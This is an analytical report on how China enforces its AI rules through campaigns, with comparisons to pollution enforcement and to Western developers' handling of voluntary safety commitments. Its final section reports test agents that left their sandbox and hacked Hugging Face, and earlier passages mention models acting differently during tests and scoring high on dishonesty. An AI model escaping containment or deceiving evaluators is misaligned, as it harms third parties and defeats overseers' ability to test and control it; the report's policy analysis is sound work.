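Cloud companies could in principle close part of this gap, because websites and models have to run on somebody's computers, but there is much less evidence that they check for filing numbers. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids companies to provide technical support, advertising or payment services to anyone they know to be endangering cybersecurity. This might cover a host that knowingly helps hackers, but it does not require hosts to ask every customer for a filing number. Phone makers face a stricter check. Apple needed permits from a second ministry to put approved models on its handsets.

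### Market access and fines

For a company that depends on its AI service for revenue, losing access to the market is almost certainly worse than a fine. Even the new ten-million-yuan maximum for critical infrastructure would be a small expense for Alibaba or ByteDance. Removal from app stores, by contrast, immediately stops new downloads, and suspension stops the whole service. The regulator can also keep a service off the market from the start by withholding its filing. It doesn't have to prove a breach or calculate a penalty, and the pressure lasts until the company satisfies the regulator.

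The loss matters less to a company that mainly sells something else. Apple had good reasons to want approval for its AI features, since its Chinese competitors already offered such features. But its iPhone shipments in China rose 24.4% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, according to MacRumors, while the features were still awaiting approval.

Losing market access is also a weak threat to someone who can cheaply replace a website. Shanghai's officials seem to have rechecked the 26 websites for this reason, to make sure the old functions hadn't come back. Personal liability probably deters operators like these more than any penalty against the business. The AlienChat and Yuyao defendants had small companies or none, and the courts sent them to prison. But prosecutors used obscenity law, so the threat of prison is much weaker for a developer who skips the security assessment but produces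 nothing criminal.

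## How do China's enforcement campaigns against AI services work?

The CAC runs a series of enforcement campaigns every year under the name Qinglang ("clear and bright") and announces its priorities in advance. In each campaign, officials across the country look for the same faults over the same few months. The CAC chose AI misuse as a central focus for 2025 (China Daily, 2025). MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reports that Shanghai's internet regulator had 54 apps removed and penalised three websites in November 2025, following a directive that Beijing had issued in April to start one of these campaigns.

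### How a campaign runs

A campaign begins with a notice from the central CAC. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* translates an example from 2026, about malicious hype against companies. The CAC addresses the notice to the cyberspace offices of every province, refers to the year's programme and sets a two-month period, starting immediately.

Each provincial office then decides how to carry out the order. In a July 2026 statement on that year's AI campaign, the CAC described how five offices had done this. The Beijing office combined regular patrols and technical screening with the platforms' own checks. The Guangdong office brought in other departments, inspected companies on site and summoned some of them. The Zhejiang office told companies to improve how their systems judge the meaning of a text and to run frequent regression tests, which show whether a change has brought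 back an old fault.

Platforms also have to search their own services. Shanghai's regulator pushed them to conduct internal audits, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Company staff and software therefore do much of the deleting, and officials probably never see most of the posts counted in a campaign's totals.

The public supplies tips. For the 2026 campaign, the CAC opened a complaints section just for AI, and Jiangsu's office opened its own, covering five kinds of violation. At the end of a phase, the CAC publishes totals and sometimes a selection of cases, presented as a warning to others.

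In a campaign, the CAC chooses which faults to target, and local offices look for companies that have them. Officials doing a routine inspection can instead start with one company and check it for any fault. A campaign may bring attention to a small company with one of the targeted faults that no official would otherwise have visited. Campaigns add no new penalties, and officials can already inspect a service at any time under the Interim Measures.

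*企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), an article by Chinese lawyers on the legal site Mondaq, describes a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product by calling a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered the product too. During a local inspection drive on generative AI, officials disagreed and told the company to complete the filing or registration it had skipped and to correct the problem. The lawyers mention no penalty and don't name the company.

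### The labelling case against ByteDance

The CAC can also act against a large company outside a campaign. On 28 April 2026, two days before announcing that year's AI campaign, it said that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively: CapCut (known in China as Jianying), a video editor; Maoxiang (also called Catbox), an app for creating and interacting with virtual characters; and Dreamina (or Jimeng), an image and video generator. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC found the problems in "recent inspections".

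Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In February 2026 the authorities announced action against people who had posted unlabelled material. They penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, including impersonations of public figures and invented incidents, according to TechNode (2026). In the April case, the CAC acted instead against a company that makes AI tools.

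Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the faults, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules. Neither Jiang nor TechNode mentions a fine, a deadline or the amount of unlabelled content. A warning does ByteDance almost no harm, so the pressure must have come mainly from the orders, the publicity and the penalties on individuals.

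Still, the CAC named all three products, and users can look for the fault themselves. Anyone with CapCut can make a clip with its AI tools and see whether a visible label appears. Checking for an embedded label takes a little more skill because it is in the file's metadata.

### The 2025 campaign

The CAC announced a three-month campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025. The first phase focused on AI products and labelling, and the second on people who use AI to impersonate others or spread rumours and pornography. By late June the first phase had covered more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and agents. The CAC also counted over 960,000 items of illegal content and nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

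Shanghai had published its own figures about a week earlier. Its officials looked for six types of violation, such as apps that digitally undress people, cloning faces or voices without permission, and unregistered AI services. They reported more than 820,000 posts removed, over 1,400 accounts penalised and about 2,700 AI agents taken down, according to TechNode (2025).

Shanghai's office and the CAC probably counted different things. Otherwise, one city accounted for about 85% of the content removed nationwide and roughly three quarters of the AI products. Shanghai's office does oversee some very large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, but ByteDance is based in Beijing and Tencent in Guangdong, so a share this high is hard to believe.

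The three-month campaign officially ended in the summer, but Shanghai's app removals and penalties came in November. Local offices can evidently keep working on a campaign's targets well after it officially ends.

### The first phase of the 2026 campaign

The CAC announced a second AI campaign on 30 April 2026, this time for four months. According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), the campaign added newer problems to its targets, such as data poisoning (tampering with training data to change a model's answers) and security risks from AI agents and digital humans. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for each phase. The first-phase targets mostly concerned how companies build and release AI.

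| First-phase target | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Services without the required filing or registration | Filing |
| Weak safety review and filtering on AI platforms | Safety review |
| Unsafe training data | Training data |
| Data poisoning | Training data |
| Poor safety management of open-source models | Model security |
| Missing labels on AI-generated content, and tools for removing labels | Content |
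| Use of AI for illegal activities, such as cloning faces and voices without permission | Content and misuse |

The first three overlap with the procedure a service has to complete before launch, so the CAC was checking, among other things, whether companies had skipped that procedure and whether companies already operating had good enough safeguards. The second phase dealt almost entirely with what people make and post.

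On 6 July the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and more than 26,000 accounts. Platforms and officials had removed over six million items of content and taken down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. The CAC didn't name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them.

Global Times, a state newspaper, wrote in English that the authorities had "removed" the 14,000 products. In its Chinese statement, the CAC used a vaguer verb for the products and accounts, *chuzhi* ("to deal with"), which could include ordering a fix. It used *xiajia* ("to take down") for the goods and datasets. Some of the 14,000 products may therefore still be online in a corrected form.

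The CAC also described improvements at five companies:

- Huawei added a special review to its app store, covering the filing and labelling of generative AI services.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which lets software recognise material that reviewers have already identified as illegal.
- Zhipu built a review model that handles several types of media and cross-checks difficult cases, such as a conversation in which the user's intention reverses after several turns.
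- DeepSeek put software that detects anomalies into its data collection and preparation, to keep malicious samples from secretly manipulating a model.
- MiniMax, which appears under its Chinese name Xiyu, identified and blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI.

The CAC accused none of the five companies and presented them as good examples. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists this announcement as the result of an investigation "involving" the companies, which makes them sound like suspects.

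Huawei's change probably matters most for enforcement. If its store now checks the generative AI filing, not just the easier algorithm filing, a developer who has skipped the official tests loses access to a major store. Developers who submit apps there will find out whether Huawei asks for the generative AI filing. DeepSeek's change is much harder to confirm because it happens inside the company before training, and the CAC gave no figures on how many bad samples the software had caught.

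### The second phase and the missing final report

The CAC published its statement on the second phase on 2 September, about when the four months were due to end. It reported that more than 5.61 million items had been cleared, 49,000 accounts penalised and 2,400 websites, apps and similar services dealt with. These figures must exclude the first phase, in which more than six million items had already been cleared.

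| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | Nearly 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The shift from products to accounts fits the second phase's targets. But the number of products may have fallen partly because the CAC listed agents among the products in July and left them out of the September total.

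The September statement contains seven groups of examples. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots, or had posted fake disaster scenes. Others had produced disturbing cartoons for children or promoted software that runs social media accounts automatically while imitating a real person. The last group is platforms whose AI agents had pornographic profiles or conversations. The CAC said those that refused to make corrections would face warnings, fines, removal or closure, but it didn't say which of them, if any, had been fined.

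The CAC replaced most characters of each name with asterisks, so one platform appears as "N\*\*t". A regular user might recognise it, but most readers can't, so they can't check whether the platform is still running or has changed anything. The CAC did not mask ByteDance's name in April.

In September the CAC called its figures the totals so far and said it would sum up the campaign's results, but it doesn't appear to have published a final report. ITHome was still quoting the September totals on 6 November, when it covered a follow-up action against AI impersonation of public figures. In that action, the authorities had cleared over 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts. The actress Wu Yue, one of those affected, said someone had faked her face and cloned her voice to sell a facial serum, according to ABC Color's *China sanciona a casi 4.000 cuentas en redes por suplantar a famosos*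 (2026).

By then the CAC was also running a two-month campaign against fake personas in short videos. AI impersonation was one of its five targets, so the official end of the AI campaign made little difference to people who impersonate celebrities.

### What the totals cannot show

The CAC doesn't say how many AI products officials examined, or how many were available in China. The number of products dealt with in the first phase rose from 3,500 in 2025 to 14,000 in 2026. This could be because more companies broke the rules, officials searched harder or the list of targets was longer. The 2026 figure also covers a somewhat longer period.

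The CAC hasn't defined "product" either. By 30 April 2026, 868 services had completed filing and 530 applications had completed registration, according to the lawyers on Mondaq. That makes 1,398, about a tenth of the 14,000 products dealt with in the following weeks, so most of those products can't have been services on the official lists. Many may have been agents that users had set up on a few large platforms, as most of Shanghai's seem to have been in 2025. If so, removing one person's chatbot character adds as much to the total as closing a company's whole service.

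The CAC also didn't break down its totals by type of violation, so we don't know how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, how many had weak filters and how many only lacked labels. This makes it much harder to judge how well China enforces its launch procedure, because the first phase was the largest published check on it.

There is no national figure for repeat offences. The closest available figure is from Shanghai's 2025 recheck, in which about one website in nine had refused to make corrections. Nobody has published a later check, even for Shanghai.

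All the national figures come from the CAC, which has an incentive to report large numbers. Xinhua and Global Times repeat them without counting independently, so their reports don't confirm them. Local figures could at least show whether they add up to the national totals, but few local offices publish them. When Shanghai released an update on the 2026 campaign, MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called the update "a rare glimpse" of how officials were enforcing the campaign.

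## Is Chinese enforcement selective, and would campaigns suit severe AI risks?

The CAC's campaign totals don't show how officials choose whom to punish. Enforcement is selective if officials punish one company and spare another, or treat it much more leniently, when both broke the same rule about equally badly. Every regulator has to set priorities, so a small number of penalties doesn't prove much unless we also know why officials spared the others.

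### Four possible causes

Officials may have too few staff to investigate every case, or they may concentrate on the faults that worry their political leaders. A local government may protect a company that pays a lot of tax, and the central government may protect one it considers strategic. The state may also be lenient with a whole industry while it is young.

| Cause | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
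|---|---|---|
| Limited staff | Officials miss breaches that take time to find, at companies of every kind | Enforcement stays weak after the agency gets more people and better tools |
| Political priorities | Officials punish sensitive faults quickly, whoever commits them | Officials ignore sensitive faults |
| Protection of local or strategic firms | A favoured company gets a milder penalty for the same breach | Similar breaches lead to similar penalties, whatever the company |
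| Leniency towards a young industry | The whole industry gets mild treatment, and the written rules get softer too | Officials punish AI companies harshly while official policy still favours growth |

To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need a list of known breaches that gives the company, type of fault, office in charge and penalty for each. She could then check whether large and small companies got the same penalty for the same fault, and whether inspectors from Beijing punished companies that local offices had let off. The CAC publishes nothing this detailed about AI. Researchers have come closer to this with pollution, which China has fought with campaigns since the mid-1990s.

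### Leniency, followed by a crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's leniency towards AI companies is deliberate. She compared draft and final rules, looked at how officials and courts applied them, and interviewed lawyers and legal scholars. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to hold them back. A weak economy and American restrictions on chip exports made it even more reluctant.

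The softening of the Interim Measures is her best evidence, because a shortage of inspectors can't explain why officials would weaken the text of a rule. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version dropped the deadline and called only for appropriate measures. Two weeks after it took effect, the CAC cleared 11 companies to launch, including Baidu and SenseTime.

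Zhang also wrote in early 2024 that no Chinese AI law had yet been used to hold an AI company accountable for infringements. That is no longer true, since Shanghai has penalised websites under the Interim Measures and the CAC has warned ByteDance. But she never expected the leniency to be permanent. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises her view that Chinese technology regulation moves through three phases: it is relaxed while companies grow, suddenly becomes strict, and then relaxes again.

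The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is her main example. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules for small online loans, and the next day Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company, had to suspend its stock market listing. Draft antitrust guidelines followed about a week later. Other agencies took these drafts as a signal from China's leaders and started their own cases, and the crackdown spread to online shopping, ride-hailing and private tutoring. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

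Zhang's account explains the timing of enforcement well, but it is an interpretation of policy and not a statistical test. It also can't easily separate leniency towards an industry from protection of its biggest companies, because both lead to mild penalties.

### Whether the effects last

In *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij writes that Chinese regulators often alternate between long periods of weak enforcement and short periods of harsh enforcement. In the weak periods, officials carry out few inspections and companies have a lot of influence over them. In the harsh periods, the central authorities watch local officials closely and penalties get tougher.

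For his earlier book, *Regulating Land and Pollution in China* (2006), van Rooij did fieldwork in three villages and several factories around Lake Dianchi, near Kunming. He was there in 2004 when a campaign against illegal use of farmland began. Village leaders who had told him a few weeks earlier that their land deals were legal now reported them as violations. He thinks this happened because the results counted in officials' performance reviews.

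However, villages could meet the campaign's targets by legalising what they had already built, which protected no farmland. In the richest village, more than two thirds of the companies reportedly couldn't afford the legalisation fees, and a village leader told van Rooij that they would find a way around the campaign. Van Rooij expected the violations to continue, but his research ended that December, before he could see the outcome.

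Van Rooij follows the pollution campaigns over a longer period. In August 1996 the central government ordered local authorities to close fifteen types of small polluting enterprise by the end of September, and they reported closing about 60,000 within months. Larger factories had until the end of 2000 to meet pollution standards, and the media reported nearly complete success. Van Rooij doubts these figures, because local governments reported on their own performance and factories had learned to pass inspections by day and discharge waste at night. Relapses were common, and the campaigns became annual.

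Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) examines a harsher approach that she calls blunt force regulation, in which officials suddenly close or restrict factories, including ones that obey the law. In data she gathered on 11 polluting industries, she found that officials had used these measures in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities between 2010 and 2015. The measures reduced air pollution more than conventional regulation did.

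In the city of Linyi, for example, officials stopped production at 57 large factories in February 2015 and cut off the electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight. They ordered another 412 factories to reduce output. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. A senior local official later estimated that the campaign had eliminated 60,000 jobs and left companies unable to repay 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in loans.

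These gains tended to fade. Van der Kamp writes that polluting industries revived production some months after a round of closures. Pollution also returned to earlier levels some months after inspection teams from Beijing visited.

Van der Kamp doesn't think a lack of staff explains the weak routine enforcement. The number of environmental officials grew steadily between 2005 and 2016, and major polluters now have devices that measure their emissions in real time. She argues that leaders in Beijing can't rely on local officials to enforce the rules, and can check a total shutdown much more easily than hundreds of separate emission limits. In the chapter *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*, she tests this against one case in southern China, rejects the usual explanations, and concludes that the aim was to scare local officials into obeying Beijing.

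Campaigns may have more lasting effects if companies know another one is coming. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* uses confidential government data on individual companies. Before China introduced regular central inspections, economically influential companies broke more environmental standards and received fewer penalties, as we would expect if officials were protecting them. Once the inspections became regular, this gap narrowed significantly, even between rounds.

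This finding is compatible with van der Kamp's, because the gap between influential companies and the rest can shrink while total pollution stays high. *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, by van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues, found that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as central control increased, but had only minor effects on pollution.

### Whom officials punish over AI

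In the published AI cases, small operators have faced the harshest consequences, including prison. Early on, they were also the most likely to lose access to the market. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store. Angela Zhang says officials ordered the removal. But large developers tend to have the filings that small ones lack, so this doesn't prove that officials would treat the two groups differently for the same breach.

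Labelling allows a closer comparison. In November 2025, the CAC had apps removed from stores for missing labels, but none of the reports on ByteDance's labelling case five months later mentions a removal. This looks like milder treatment of a large company, but these are only two cases, and the apps in November may have had worse faults.

Size hasn't always protected ByteDance, either. In 2018 its news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content, and the authorities told the company to make its content conform to socialist values. This suggests that the subject of a breach can matter more than who commits it.

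The published penalties mostly concern content, labels or personal data, and very few concern technical safety. The 2026 campaign also targeted weak safety review and unsafe training data, but in its statements on the two phases, the CAC didn't name any model developer penalised for either problem.

It named large developers as examples of improvement instead. In September, according to Xinhua, it reported that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output. The platforms it accused of breaches appeared under masked names. Officials may have found nothing seriously wrong at the large developers, or may have dealt with problems privately.

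None of these published penalties concerns a severe-risk failure by a major developer, such as releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials may have imposed such a penalty without publishing it. Even if they never have, that wouldn't necessarily be selective enforcement, because there may have been no rule to enforce. The national standard has no test for such dangers, and the Interim Measures don't apply to models that a company only uses internally.

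Political priorities therefore seem to best explain which faults officials pursue. Leniency towards the industry probably explains why large developers mostly face orders and warnings. The number of filed services kept growing during the 2026 campaign, so the CAC was tightening its control of content without closing the market. Officials may also be protecting particular companies, but only case-by-case data could show it. A lack of staff probably contributes too, since the CAC reportedly struggled to keep up with filings in 2024, but van der Kamp's work gives reason to doubt that hiring more people would be enough.

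### The case for campaigns

Campaigns are fast. Linyi's air improved within months, and in 1996 local authorities reported tens of thousands of closures about as quickly. Zhang Linghan (2026) defends quick, targeted intervention as a way for China to keep up with technological change in *Progressive AI regulation*, an opinion article in China Daily. If researchers found that a type of model could help attack power grids, a campaign could have every provincial office looking for such models within weeks.

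But speed only helps if officials can tell which models are dangerous. They can see whether a factory is running, but they have to test a model to find out whether it has a dangerous capability. Closing a service also does little good if the developer has already published the model's weights, because other people will have copies.

Campaigns also mobilise companies that can do work the regulator can't. During the 2026 campaign, platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili improved their detection systems and expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, according to Xinhua. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo started rechecking apps already listed. Help from platforms would be less useful against severe risks, because they can see what people post but not what happens inside a developer's laboratory. Cloud companies might be able to help more, for example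 by reporting customers who train very large models.

Uncertainty could be a further advantage, because a company that doesn't know when inspectors will arrive or how harsh they will be has a reason to follow the rules all year. However, van der Kamp found that unpredictable punishment can discourage compliance when officials also punish companies that have done nothing wrong. After one crackdown on waste recycling, a factory owner refused to move to a cleaner industrial park because he didn't trust the government to consider him clean enough even after the move. An AI developer might similarly decide not to pay for safeguards if the next campaign could shut it down anyway.

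Officials could avoid much of this problem by making the rules clear and keeping inspection dates secret. The CAC currently announces its campaigns in advance, so companies have a fairly good idea of when to be careful.

### The case against campaigns

The pollution research gives good reason to expect violations to return after a campaign. But regular campaigns may work better than isolated ones, and the CAC has now run AI campaigns two years in a row. Campaigns can also lead to permanent rules. According to *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection*, central inspections led local governments to pass more and better environmental laws, especially where the legal basis had been weak. A campaign on severe AI risks could have a similar effect if it ended with a new test in the national standard.

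Companies can also hide problems. Just as factories discharged waste at night, a developer could show inspectors a safer version of its model than the one it normally runs. China's environmental regulator turned to hotlines and public hearings when it couldn't trust local reports. The CAC could similarly combine a hotline for AI employees with unannounced tests. These methods would probably catch a company that cheated with a public chatbot. They would work less well for models used internally, and no device can measure dangerous capabilities continuously, as sensors do for smoke. Some models also behave differently during tests, so a developer might mislead inspectors without meaning to.

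Another weakness is that campaigns tend to follow harms that people can already see. Van Rooij writes that they pursue prominent targets, sometimes after a scandal. Zhang Linghan describes Chinese regulators as stepping in once AI applications have begun to cause tangible social concern, and regards this as a strength. A model's unused ability to design a pathogen draws no complaints, unlike fake celebrities and pornographic chatbots. Regulators can choose to look further ahead, as the CAC did when it added data poisoning to its list for 2026.

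I think the hardest problem to solve is that some disasters only need to happen once.

If a severe accident were equally likely in every month, a four-month campaign that removed the danger completely while it lasted would still leave two thirds of the year's risk. Pollution control has similar gaps, but officials can clean up after a bad winter and do better the next year. Angela Zhang warns that China's forceful responses can come so late that a crisis is extremely costly to reverse, citing Covid-19 and the property market.

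A defender of campaigns could answer that China also requires models to be assessed before launch all year round. Campaigns could test whether that assessment works, for instance by having inspectors retest a random sample of filed models. This would be a sensible use of campaigns for severe risks, once the assessment covers those risks. If campaigns were the main safeguard, developers would go unchecked for too much of the year.

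### When a Western regulator chooses one company

Selective enforcement also occurs in the West, and van Rooij notes that Western authorities also run campaigns. *The politics of environmental enforcement* compares how American states enforce a federal waste law. States with Democratic governors carried out fewer inspections on average than states with Republican governors, although outside the South they didn't take punitive action less often.

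OpenAI says that California's lawsuit singles it out. To judge this, we would need to know whether other developers caused comparable harm and whether the attorney general took no action against them. One lawsuit isn't enough to tell, and a prosecutor with limited staff may reasonably start with the clearest case.

But California has to state its accusations publicly and persuade a judge, and OpenAI can contest them in court before the judge orders any changes. Van Rooij found that during China's 1996 pollution campaign, officials closed small factories without properly telling the owners how to challenge the decision.

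## What happens when a Western developer misses its own safety commitment?

Western developers that missed a safety commitment, or seemed to, have mostly faced criticism, though California has sued OpenAI. The developers themselves chose the more expensive consequences, such as stopping a training run.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find weaknesses), protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. The commitments contained no penalties, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

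Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, one commitment mentions "protecting children" but doesn't define what counts as doing so.

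Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no audio or visual models |
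| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported what its model can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
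| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 23%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies with a score of zero but the published score grid lists at 100%.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a zero doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company that guards its weights well without disclosing how scored the same as one that leaves them unprotected. They concede that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that describing security measures in detail could help thieves. But for each weight-security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy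 it, which suggests that the others could safely reveal more.

The researchers justify counting silence as a failure by pointing out that the companies made these commitments publicly and say they support transparency. This method also prevents a company from getting full marks by publishing nothing.

The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. None of the 30 indicators covered how securely a company contains a model while testing it, and OpenAI, the top scorer, failed at this in 2026.

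### Missed deadlines and late evaluations

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft consisting largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. The Midas Project is a non-profit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and has made most of the accusations described here, so its articles are one side of each dispute.

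xAI's August framework set an unusually clear limit by committing not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. It replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The precise limit made the apparent breach easy to spot, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered. Gallagher reports no penalty for either the late framework or the coding model.

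Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

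A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a second reply, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's term for a system card). Based on the timing, the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that for seven days Google had pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. If this is correct, Google published the evaluation a week late, and the only consequence Gallagher describes is that Google faced awkward questions.

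### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it could help someone do significant damage through hacking. The framework requires extra safeguards to stop models with this classification from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

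The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about when the framework requires safeguards. The Midas Project interprets it as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability, which would mean OpenAI broke its own rule the day it released the model. OpenAI says they are required only if a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

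OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex did not show this autonomy. The company bases this claim on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replies that OpenAI can't rule out such autonomy, because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

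OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, also found none. She adds that OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

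The public learned how OpenAI interpreted its framework from a document released with the model, and this timing weakens the company's case. If OpenAI had clarified the framework a month earlier, critics could have attacked the clarification, but they would have had much less reason to accuse the company of breaking its rules. Even someone who accepts OpenAI's interpretation has to trust the company's tests to conclude that it complied.

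Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to settle the question before the release. In China, a provincial office would have decided what the rule meant, perhaps arbitrarily, and the company would have had to wait. OpenAI faced bad headlines and a possible investigation by California's attorney general, whose office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

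In September 2026, The Midas Project made an accusation that is easier to check. That May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

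Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the next three releases contain no tiers. These were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anyone can check this by reading the system cards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity.

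That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published a rating, though not the one it had promised. It is poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI may have assessed this risk privately. But Forlini writes that the company had committed to publishing its risk assessments, and by September outsiders had good reason to want to see this one.

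### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In July 2026, it was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal research model, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

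The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down without help and disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July (Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). California writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. The two accounts differ on who alerted whom, but in both, OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days.

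Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI had known since late May that models it was testing had reached the open internet. An internal team noticed this more than six weeks before the attack. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It also concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI wasn't using those guardrails in its most dangerous tests.

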